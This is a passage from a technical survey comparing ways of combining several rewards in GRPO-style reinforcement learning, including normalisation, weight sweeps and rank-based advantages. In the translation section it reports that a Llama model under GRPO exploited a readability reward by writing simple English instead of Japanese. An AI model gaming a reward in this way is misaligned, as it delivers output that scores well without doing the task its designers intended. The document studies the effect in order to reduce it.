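Weights of 1 and 0.5 give influences of 0.89 and 0.45, whatever the units of the two rewards. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with $K$ equal weights, every influence is $1/\sqrt K$. The same algebra gives the result for unequal weights.

After normalisation, each reward's influence still depends on the correlation between the rewards. Two equally weighted rewards with a correlation of $r$ each have an influence of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. For the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of −0.3, ordinary GRPO gave the first an influence of −0.10, whereas per-reward normalisation gives each of them 0.59. As the correlation approaches −1, the rewards cancel and both influences approach zero. If the weights are unequal, an influence can still be negative. With weights of 1 and 0.1 and the same correlation of −0.3,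 the lighter reward has an influence of −0.21, so training works against it even though its weight is positive.

When every answer in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO cancels the preference weight because it divides by the group's standard deviation. GDPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the weight still has an effect. Suppose the correctness check has a weight of 1 and the preference reward a weight of 0.1, and that every answer is correct in half the groups in a batch, while both rewards vary and are uncorrelated in the other half. The advantages then have a standard deviation of 0.14 in the all-correct groups and 1.41 in the others, whereas under ordinary GRPO it would be 1 in both. Under GDPO, the weight cancels only if the check doesn't vary within any group in the batch.

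Normalising first has a second benefit when an answer check is combined with a preference model. In a group of $G$ responses, the highest and lowest standardised scores can differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$, while the standardised check separates correct from wrong answers by at least 2. A wrong answer therefore can't outscore a correct one as long as $w_P/w_O$ is below $\sqrt{2/G}$, which is 0.5 for groups of 8 and 0.35 for groups of 16. Raw preference scores don't provide this guarantee because they are unbounded.

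### Which differences GRPO merges

*GDPO* motivates the method differently, arguing that GRPO throws away information. The table gives the size of the advantages for two responses and two equally weighted rewards, each 0 or 1. The advantage is positive for the better response and negative for the other.

| How the responses differ | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Per-reward normalisation |
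|---|---|---|---|---|
| They earn the same rewards | (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One earns one reward more | (0, 1) or (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One earns both, the other neither | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each earns the reward that the other misses | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*GDPO* gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when computing the standard deviation. GRPO gives a response that wins on both rewards the same advantage as one that wins on a single reward, while per-reward normalisation gives it twice the advantage. The larger advantage seems reasonable if both rewards measure something real.

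If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group, both methods give zero advantages. *GDPO* claims that three responses with equal totals can still receive non-zero advantages, and gives rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as an example. At equal weights this is wrong, because the first reward standardises to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and the second to the opposite, so they sum to zero.

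The methods differ on such conflicts when the weights are unequal. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.9, and one response earns only the first reward while another earns only the second. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, as though the first were clearly better. Per-reward normalisation gives +0.1 and −0.1, which reflects the small difference between the weights.

*GDPO* also counts the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and finds that its own method produces far more as the number of responses or rewards grows. This count is weak evidence of better training, because a random third reward would also raise it and only make training worse. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes a response that earns one reward from a response that earns both, but in *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment, models trained this way never learned the required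 format.

### MO-GRPO on bandits and translation

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 50 actions. Each action has a hidden value, and three rewards give noisy measurements of it, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. With groups of 8 and five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which either failed to learn the two less variable rewards or learned them slowly.

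Normalisation works well in the bandit because all three rewards measure the same underlying value. The reward with the widest spread is therefore the noisiest, and dividing each reward by its spread increases the relative influence of the more reliable ones. With a preference model, dividing by the spread can instead amplify noise, because a narrow spread may mean that the responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance.

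The translation experiments trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, for accuracy, and jReadability, for ease of reading. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. Each cell gives the BLEURT and jReadability scores and, for trained models, the win rate in that comparison.

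| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama exploited the jReadability reward, which penalises difficult Japanese words, by writing no Japanese at all. One of its translations was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO lost most of the readability gain but kept the accuracy. With MO-GRPO, Sarashina reached a BLEURT of 0.69, close to the 0.70 it reached when BLEURT was its only reward.

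GRPO's trade-off also worsened with larger groups. When the group grew from 2 to 6 samples per prompt, Sarashina's readability under GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 while BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores barely changed. The trade-off doesn't appear with every model, though, as GRPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen's readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering BLEURT.

A language model, rather than people, judged the translations, and its win rates don't always follow the rewards. Qwen's two average scores hardly changed under MO-GRPO, yet it won 88.8% of comparisons, so by the judge's assessment the translations improved in some way that neither average captures.

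The Chinese experiments suggest that much of MO-GRPO's lead over GRPO came from a faulty readability metric. Without a penalty for non-Chinese text, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. GRPO's win rate was 33.2% and MO-GRPO's was 71.7%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty, GRPO's non-Chinese share fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Normalisation limits the damage from a reward that a model can exploit, but in this case fixing the reward helped nearly as much.

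Ichihara and colleagues' one test that combines a separate preference model with a fixed objective measure is harder to interpret. They trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions, using a preference model that tends to favour long answers and a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the preference score ended at 5.51 and the length score at 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the untrained model as the best outcome when two rewards conflict. But the same result could occur if the rewards had mostly cancelled and the model had learned little, and we can't tell which happened from the two training scores.

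### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

*GDPO*'s experiments use only objective rewards. In the tool-calling task, the format reward is 0 or 1 and the reward for correct calls ranges from −3 to 3. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.81%, compared with 30.18% for GRPO, and 80.66% of its outputs had the right format, compared with 76.33%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences shrank to 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

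For mathematics, the rewards were a correct final answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the length limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

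GDPO's largest lead over GRPO in the paper is 6.3 points, on the smallest model, but this only returns the model to about its score before training. GDPO avoided a loss that GRPO caused, while also making the answers far shorter. The two larger models still lost accuracy on AIME under GDPO.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. *GDPO*'s claim that its method "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore true of length in this task but not of accuracy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 6.3 points is about two problems. *GDPO* averages 16 answers to each problem, which reduces the variation from sampling answers but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

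Both rewards here are 0 or 1, so the gain must come from something other than matching their units. Normalising each reward separately strengthens whichever one is closer to unanimous within a group. If one response in a group of 16 is correct and half of the 16 respect the length limit, independently of correctness, the influence of correctness is 0.44 under GRPO and 0.71 under GDPO. That would help most on hard questions. The smallest model's results fit this, since it gained most on AIME, where its accuracy before training was lowest. But the two larger models had their lowest initial accuracy on Minerva, another of the five benchmarks, and there GDPO and GRPO ended within a point of each other. Once nearly every response is short enough, a single overlong one among 16 gets a standardised length score of −3.87, which may be why violations became so rare. No experiment tests either explanation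 separately. Even with normalisation, the smallest model still learned the easy length reward first, within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

The coding experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for length, which was given only to code that passed every test. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, at similar lengths. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, pass rates were nearly the same for both methods, between 0.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher with GDPO. GDPO's gains were then in length and errors. On Codecontests, for example, it reduced overlong responses from 19.3% to 15.8% and code with errors from 3.9% to 2.5%.

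### Continuous scores from judge models

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies GDPO's calculation to image captions, where the scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The first reward is the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point at in the picture. The second is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers. The third is a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, and is the closest to a preference reward. All three depend on AI models' judgement.

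GRPO uses only the total of each response's rewards to compute advantages, so captions with the same total get the same advantage even if their individual rewards differ. Per-reward normalisation breaks those ties, but it also creates new ones between responses in a group whose rescaled scores happen to have the same total.

Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and report gains on three kinds of benchmark: from 43.3 to 50.8 for correctness and completeness, from 70.0 to 75.0 for usefulness in answering questions, and from −34.0 to −3.8 for pairwise preference. They say the normalisation worked better than ordinary GRPO. The gains are measured between the untrained model and the whole system, which also has new rewards and a length rule, so they don't measure what normalisation contributed.

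### What dividing by the spread loses

Suppose four answers are about equally pleasant to read, and the preference model gives them almost the same score. Both weights are 1, and the last column again leaves out the batch step.

| Response | Answer check | Preference score | Ordinary GRPO | Per-reward normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | +0.98 | +0.37 |
| B | 1 | 2.02 | +1.02 | +1.63 |
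| C | 0 | 2.03 | −0.96 | +0.26 |
| D | 0 | 1.99 | −1.04 | −2.26 |

The widest gap between preference scores is 0.04, between C and D. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means people would choose C over D 51% of the time. The gap has almost no effect in ordinary GRPO, but per-reward normalisation turns it into 2.5 standard deviations, which is enough for training to reinforce a wrong answer.

Ordinary GRPO can also magnify noise, but only when the *totals* are nearly tied. Per-reward normalisation can do so when just one reward is nearly tied, even if another clearly separates the responses. In their sample code, Ichihara and colleagues add 0.0001 to each standard deviation, but this is too small to matter here because the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.016. A constant of 0.5 would suppress the noise, but the designer would have to choose it to suit the preference model's scale,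 and the method was supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

Standardising a reward within each group removes the size of real differences between responses. A response that beats the others by three points gets the same standardised score as one that beats them by three hundredths of a point, if the rest of the group is spread out in proportion. This loses some information when the rewards are raw Bradley-Terry scores, because the gap between two scores measures how reliably people prefer one response to the other.

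Outliers cause the opposite problem by shrinking the normalised differences between the other scores. If three captions score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the best and worst are 2.45 standard deviations apart. If a fourth caption scores 0, those same two captions are only 0.27 standard deviations apart. Ye and colleagues deliberately set the language score to zero for captions that are much too long or too short. In a group with one such caption, the model mostly learns to avoid the bad length and learns little from the differences in language quality among the other captions.

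A fixed scale avoids the problem of near-ties. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those figures throughout training. Reward hacking disappeared, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They object to the fixed version because the figures differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable. In their data, mean readability ranges from 0.43 to 0.74 across models and kinds of text, but its standard deviation ranges only from 0.13 to 0.23. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation would correct for the larger variation, which is in the mean. For a preference model with noisy scores, this looks safer, though it still needs testing.

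### Using only the order of the scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and discard the distances between scores altogether. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is good at telling which response is better and bad at telling by how much. Their algorithm ranks the responses in a group and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, then

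$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

In a group of four, the advantages are always +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, so one extreme score can no longer push the others closer together. However, near-ties are spaced just as widely. Preference scores of 2.03, 2.02, 2.00 and 1.99 would receive these same four values, which are further apart than their standardised scores. Choi and colleagues count this as a strength because it amplifies small differences that are reliable, but a difference that predicts 51% of choices is not reliable.

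They trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and to chat, with eight responses per prompt, and asked GPT-5 to compare their responses with those from ordinary GRPO. After the same number of training steps, the 8-billion-parameter model won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. Across the tasks and model sizes, rank-based training reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

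Part of that speed may come from larger updates. For groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 1.71 under the rank formula, so the random part of each update is about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this and observe that the rank-trained model moves away from its starting point faster. Comparing the two methods after the same number of training steps therefore mixes the effect of using ranks with the effect of larger updates. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would give a fairer baseline.

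Each of their runs used a single reward model, so the results do not show how ranks behave in a mixture. Ranking the weighted total would not solve the original problem, because the order of the totals still depends on the units of each reward. Ranking an answer check on its own makes little sense, since the formula would have to order eight equally correct answers. The natural combination is to rank only the preference scores and add the resulting values to the raw check. The preference part then spans exactly 4 points in every group, and a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one while the preference weight is below a quarter of the check's.

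### The setting in Hugging Face's trainer

The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library supports both orders through its `multi_objective_aggregation` option. The default, `sum_then_normalize`, is ordinary GRPO with a weighted sum, while `normalize_then_sum` normalises each reward before taking the weighted sum.

The same weights have different effects under the two settings. For the four answers in the first table, weights of 1 and 1 under the default correspond to weights of 1 for the check and 0.55 for the preference reward applied after normalisation, and the second figure would be different in another group. Anyone who switches settings therefore has to choose the weights again. The trainer logs the mean and standard deviation of every reward, which is enough for a first estimate of how far the old effective weights were from their nominal values.

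## How the learned behaviour changes with the weight

Normalisation makes each weight's effect more predictable, but the designer still has to choose the weights. The most direct way to see what a weight does is to train the same model several times, changing only the weights, and compare the results. Such sweeps are rare because each setting needs its own training run. Of the five described here, three used GRPO, and none had people compare the models trained with different weights.

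### Image quality against correct lettering

In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw scenes that contain a given phrase in a given colour. The preference reward came from PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images, and was divided by 26 to bring it close to the range of the other rewards. The objective reward for spelling came from a text-recognition program, and the one for colour was a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes" to a question such as "purple text?".

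With all three weights at 1, the model learned to spell and colour the text, but its PickScore barely moved. Lyu and colleagues then raised the PickScore weight to 4, 7 and 10 and left the other two at 1. The PickScore reward rose with its weight, while text and colour accuracy fell. They plot these results as curves and give no figures for the individual weights.

PickScore varies very little, so a weight of 10 is less extreme than it sounds. Over the equal-weight run, the PickScore reward rose from 0.855 to 0.869, while the text reward rose from 0.654 to 0.943. To illustrate how each reward's influence would change over the sweep, suppose that within a group the PickScore reward has a standard deviation of 0.02, the other two rewards each have one of 0.2, and all three are uncorrelated. These standard deviations are invented.

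| PickScore weight | Influence of PickScore | Influence of text and of colour, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On these assumptions, even a weight of 10 only makes the three rewards equal. Lyu and colleagues also trained a model on the text reward alone, which amounts to a PickScore weight of zero. The model's spelling improved, but its PickScore dropped quickly.

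They also compared the sweep with per-reward normalisation at equal weights. In describing the sweep, they report that normalisation gave a higher PickScore than a weight of 4 and the best text and colour scores of any run, but their main results only partly support this.

| Training | Colour | Text | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Ordinary GRPO, equal weights | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
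| Full method, advantages divided by 3 | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Full method, advantages not divided | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

The full method normalises each reward and also samples images differently, branching several from a shared early draft. The standard version divides the summed advantages by the number of rewards, and its text score is slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. Only the version without this division leads on all three scores. For three uncorrelated rewards, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1.73 without the division, 0.58 with it, and 1 in ordinary GRPO. The last row therefore reflects both a better balance and a stronger training signal.

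The third row is cleaner evidence for normalisation, because PickScore rose substantially even though the advantages were smaller than in ordinary GRPO. Branching alone improved PickScore only modestly. The experiment shows that equal weights on the raw scores gave PickScore too little influence. It is weaker evidence that normalisation works better than a well-chosen fixed weight, since the sweep included no weights between 1 and 4 and never changed the balance between text and colour.

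### Web pages that look good and web pages that work

In *WebUIProof*, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write web pages. They used PPO and standardised advantages over a whole batch instead of a group, so their numbers don't carry over directly to GRPO. As a proxy for human preference, a vision model scored screenshots for layout and polish. The objective reward was the share of actions that worked when a program clicked buttons and filled in forms on the page. A third reward, for features of the code, had a fixed weight of 0.1.

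As Tsai and colleagues moved weight from appearance to the interaction tests, the share of pages that passed every test rose from about 0.28 to 0.37, and the share that built without errors rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. The visual score fell; it was about 0.70 with a weight of 0.8 on appearance and 0.1 on the tests. They chose weights of 0.6 for appearance, 0.3 for the tests and 0.1 for the code. In separate runs, training on appearance alone produced attractive pages that often did not work, while training on the tests alone produced working pages that looked plain.

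The visual and functional rewards conflict only partly. On Tsai and colleagues' benchmark, which gives half credit for partly completed tasks, the model scored 26.1% before reinforcement learning, 38.8% after training with only the visual reward, and 41.8% after training with the full mixture. The visual reward produced most of the functional gain even though it doesn't test any buttons. A blank page or a visible error message receives a visual score of zero, so both rewards are higher for pages that build. The weight mainly matters for pages that already load, where more effort on decoration can mean less on behaviour.

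### Restoring photographs faithfully or attractively

Super-resolution models turn a blurred or low-resolution photograph into a sharp one. They have to invent some of the missing detail, and the most attractive detail is not always the most accurate. In *FoA-SR*, Algarni and Ju (2026) trained three versions of one such model: a faithful version rewarded for closeness to the true high-resolution image, an aesthetic version rewarded by four automatic estimates of how good a picture looks, and a hybrid version rewarded by the average of the two rewards.

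Algarni and Ju used a method related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs instead of computing GRPO advantages. The starting model produced four candidates for each of 500 photographs, and training made the candidate with the highest reward more likely relative to the one with the lowest. A weight therefore has an effect only if it changes which candidate scores highest or lowest. Algarni and Ju rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 within the four candidates, so differences in units did not determine the balance between metrics.

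The table gives results on RealSR, a set of real photographs. PSNR and LPIPS compare the result with the true image, and a lower LPIPS is better. CLIPIQA and MUSIQ estimate visual quality without using the true image.

| Version | PSNR | LPIPS | CLIPIQA | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.72 | 0.279 | 0.615 | 69.5 |
| Faithful | 24.86 | 0.250 | 0.554 | 66.6 |
| Hybrid | 22.64 | 0.325 | 0.712 | 72.7 |
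| Aesthetic | 20.91 | 0.404 | 0.717 | 73.1 |

With equal weights, the hybrid version gains nearly all of the available attractiveness with about half of the loss in accuracy. It covers 97% of the distance from the faithful version to the aesthetic one on CLIPIQA and 93% on MUSIQ, but only 56% on PSNR and 49% on LPIPS. Algarni and Ju see the hybrid as a compromise that hides a choice users should make themselves, and they recommend the faithful version for faces, documents and scientific images. For holiday photographs, the hybrid looks like a good trade-off, at least by these metrics.

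They also report that the faithful and aesthetic rewards picked different winners for 78.4% of the photographs, which they treat as evidence that the two aims differ. But two unrelated rankings of four candidates would pick different winners 75% of the time. The average rank correlation between the rewards was −0.03, so they were unrelated rather than opposed on the starting model's outputs. Even so, training on either reward made the model worse on most measures of the other. Checking the correlation between two rewards before training can therefore miss a conflict that appears only once the model starts to change.

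### Two sweeps with little effect

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedCaseAgent*, used GRPO to train a model that plans medical case reports from a patient's notes and images. The reward had six parts, all scored automatically: valid use of search tools, finding the published article about the patient, supporting evidence, coverage of the patient's facts, placement of images, and a formula for overall quality. None estimated human preference, so the experiment tests only the balance among objective rewards. The default weight profile gave tool use and image placement 0.10 each and the other four parts 0.20 each.

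| Weight profile | Patient facts | Image placement | Recognising novelty | Report quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.30 | 74.12 | 59.08 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| All equal | 85.08 | 73.95 | 58.21 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
| More weight on retrieval and evidence | 84.79 | 72.49 | 60.02 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| More weight on quality and images | 83.25 | 74.63 | 57.85 | 66.86 | 70.65 |

The averages lie within 1.03 points of each other. The individual scores moved little, and not always in the expected direction. Tripling the weight on image placement raised that score by half a point, and halving the weight on patient facts lowered that score by up to three points. But report quality fell from 67.23 to 66.86 under the profile that raised its weight from 0.20 to 0.30, and image placement fell slightly under equal weights, although its weight rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Chu and colleagues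 give no error bars, so some of these differences may be chance. Removing the reward for finding the patient's article had a larger effect, lowering recognition of novelty from 59.08 to 55.78 and the average to 69.83.

In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model that writes prompts for an image generator, which then produces posters and other graphic designs. The reward combined nine scores. ImageReward, a network trained on human comparisons, and NIMA, which predicts aesthetic ratings, measured preference, while most of the others measured how well the design matched the specification. In a second run, they moved weight from the perceptual scores, which include both preference scores, to lettering and layout. The weight on text accuracy rose from 0.125 to 0.300.

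That overstates the change, because the reward formula divides by the sum of the weights, which is 0.75 for the default weights and 1 for the new ones. The table therefore gives each score's share of the total weight, for designs to which all the scores apply.

| Score | Share, default | Share, new | Result, default | Result, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 17% | 30% | 0.709 | 0.648 |
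| Number of components, against the reference image | 17% | 22% | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Number of components, against the specification | 17% | 22% | 0.464 | 0.437 |
| Colour accuracy | 17% | 16% | 0.468 | 0.491 |
| ImageReward | 7% | 4% | 0.514 | 0.431 |

All three scores that gained weight got worse, and colour improved although its share of the weight hardly changed. A trade-off can't explain this, because the model trained with the new weights did worse even on the reward it was meant to maximise. If we apply the new weights to the published averages of all nine scores, that model gets 0.525 and the model trained with the default weights gets 0.558. Chance and incomplete training are likelier causes. Each setting had only one run, and the default result matches the one Deganutti and colleagues report for training on only 50 designs.

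They explain this by saying that standardising within the group already rescales every metric by its variance, which makes hand-tuned weights largely redundant. But their formulas standardise only the combined reward, so the metrics still differ in spread. The experiment shows that raising a weight does not guarantee a better score, but not that weights have no effect in GRPO.

### When the weight matters

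A change of weights can alter training only as far as it alters the advantages. Take two rewards with equal spread and a correlation of $r$ within the group. One designer weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and another weights them 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation between the two designers' advantages is

$$\frac{0.32 + 0.68\,r}{0.68 + 0.32\,r}$$

| Correlation between the rewards | Correlation between the advantages |
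|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 |

Changing the weights to favour objective quality instead of human preference barely changes the trained model if the two rewards mostly agree, but it produces an unrelated training signal if they conflict.

The rewards in *MedCaseAgent* overlap by design. Covering the required sections of a report earns credit under both patient facts and image placement, and valid citations earn credit under both evidence and image placement. The quality formula is largely a blend of structure, evidence and coverage. The weight profiles were also fairly similar. Even if all six rewards had equal spreads and were uncorrelated, the advantages under the default profile would have a correlation of 0.80 with those under the profile favouring quality and images. If the spreads were equal and every pair of rewards had a correlation of 0.5, the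 correlation between the advantages would be 0.97.

The learned behaviour is also insensitive to the weight of a saturated reward, because a reward drops out of the advantages once every response in a group earns the same score. Chu and colleagues say they gave their formatting rewards low weights because these rewards tend to saturate early. Those weights can still matter at the start of training, when some responses break the formatting rules.

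Weights matter most when the rewards favour different responses and their weighted spreads are similar. If one reward dominates the total, moderate changes in the other's weight have little effect. In the invented PickScore example, raising PickScore's weight from 1 to 4 lowers the text reward's influence only from 0.71 to 0.68. A sweep over too narrow a range can therefore make a weight seem unimportant when a larger change would alter the model considerably.

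### Choosing a fixed weight

Most designers set the weights by hand. Deganutti and colleagues gave three groups of scores equal weight and divided each group's weight equally among its scores. This is sensible, because otherwise a quality measured by five metrics would get more weight than one measured by two. But the groups still won't have equal influence unless their scores also have similar spreads and correlations.

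A grid search trains one model for each combination of weights and keeps the best. It works for one or two weights but takes too much compute beyond that. Chu and colleagues estimate that training their planner took about 192 GPU-hours, including a supervised stage that a sweep would not have to repeat. If six weights have a fixed sum, five can be chosen freely, and trying three values for each would take 243 runs, or up to 47,000 GPU-hours. To use less compute, one can measure the spread of each reward on a few hundred groups, calculate each reward's influence, and search only over weights that change these influences noticeably.

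Designers can also fit the weights to human choices. The procedure uses the Bradley-Terry model again, but with the weights as the unknowns. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the designer looks for the weights that make their choices most probable:

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(w_P(P_i - P_j) + w_O(O_i - O_j)\big)$$

Suppose 65% of people choose the higher-scoring of two correct answers whose preference scores differ by one point. This gives $w_P = \ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. Suppose also that 80% choose a correct answer over a wrong one whose preference score is two points higher. Then $w_O - 2w_P = \ln 4 = 1.39$, so $w_O = 2.62$. People in this example treat correctness as worth about 4.2 preference points. Fitting this ratio requires pairs in which the two rewards disagree and someone has checked which answers are correct.

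Weights fitted to human judgements also reproduce people's mistakes. If annotators overlook factual errors, the fit gives correctness too little weight. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) reports a related problem in a model trained with GRPO to write peer reviews of scientific papers. One version used a reward aligned with human evaluations of reviews, and another weighted all aspects equally. The human-aligned reward penalised some features usually associated with strong reviews, and the equally weighted version wrote more substantive feedback.

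### Why the training scores cannot settle the choice

A designer who compares reward weights by a combined score has already chosen the weights in that score. If training works, the model trained on a weighted sum should do best on that sum. *GDB-Reward*'s combined score uses the default weights, and the model trained with them scores higher, 0.530 to 0.508. A plain average of several benchmarks is also a weighting. In *MedCaseAgent*, this average counts a point of image placement the same as a point of report quality, and the experiment gives no reason to value them equally.

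Reporting the scores separately, as Tsai and colleagues do, avoids this problem but doesn't settle which weight to use. Their sweep can show roughly how much visual quality a designer gives up to get working buttons, but not whether users would accept that trade-off.

Reusing the training scores for evaluation is another problem, because a model may have learned to raise those scores without improving its output. Measures left out of the reward provide a partial check. On RealSR, Algarni and Ju's faithful model improved on two held-out measures of closeness to the true image. On a second test set, DIV2K, it got worse on both, although its PSNR rose from 18.69 to 19.63. In *GDB-Reward*, training with the stronger of two image generators raised the combined score from 0.560 to 0.647. But the score fell from 65.0 to 61.6 on a separate test, in which language models judged whether the design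 still conveyed its intended message.

Other automatic measures can miss the same things as the reward, so people eventually need to judge preference. The existing human checks tested other things. In *WebUIProof*, people agreed with the automatic tester on 85 of 100 results from the trained Qwen model, which supports the measure of function but not the measure of appearance. In *MedCaseAgent*, 32 clinicians made 160 comparisons between published case reports and reports from a version of the system built on GPT-5.4, but they were not asked to compare weight profiles.

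A suitable test would have people compare responses from models trained with different weights, without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts would be ones not used in training or in choosing the weights. The test would also check correctness separately, since readers may prefer a fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong. Detecting small differences takes many comparisons. With 160 independent judgements, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split takes nearly 800 judgements.

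## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Several recent papers claim that a sweep over fixed weights misses some of the best trade-offs. This is true when a designer ranks single responses, but mostly false for the average scores that reinforcement learning optimises, provided the model can vary its responses.

### The argument from non-convex fronts

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual form of the argument, which has four steps.

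1. Plot each outcome as a point, with its preference score on one axis and its objective score on the other. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine the line's slope.
2. Maximising the weighted sum means pushing this line outwards until it touches the last reachable point.
3. If the Pareto front has a dent (a non-convex part), the last point is always beside the dent and never inside it, whatever the slope.
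4. A language model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear, non-convex way. Its front therefore has dents, and fixed weights miss the trade-offs inside them.

The first three steps are sound geometry, and three invented responses are enough to illustrate them.

| Response | Preference | Quality | Sum at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum at weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
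| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the weights add up to 1, C always scores 0.4, while the better of A and B scores at least 0.5, so no weights rank C first. C is still on the Pareto front of these responses, because A has lower quality than C and people like B less than they like C.

If these three responses form a GRPO group and the two rewards are weighted equally, A and B each get an advantage of +0.71 and C gets −1.41, so training discourages C, the balanced response. Per-reward normalisation can't rank C first either, because within a group it only changes the weights.

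### Why the set of average scores has no dents

The fourth step is the weak one. A language model gives every possible response a probability, and training tries to raise the average score. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its pair of scores, the pair of averages is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Mixing two policies in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ mixes their averages in the same proportions:

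$$J(\lambda\pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)$$

Every point on the straight line between two reachable averages is therefore reachable too. This makes the set of reachable averages convex, so its front never curves inward. For example, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than C on both scores.

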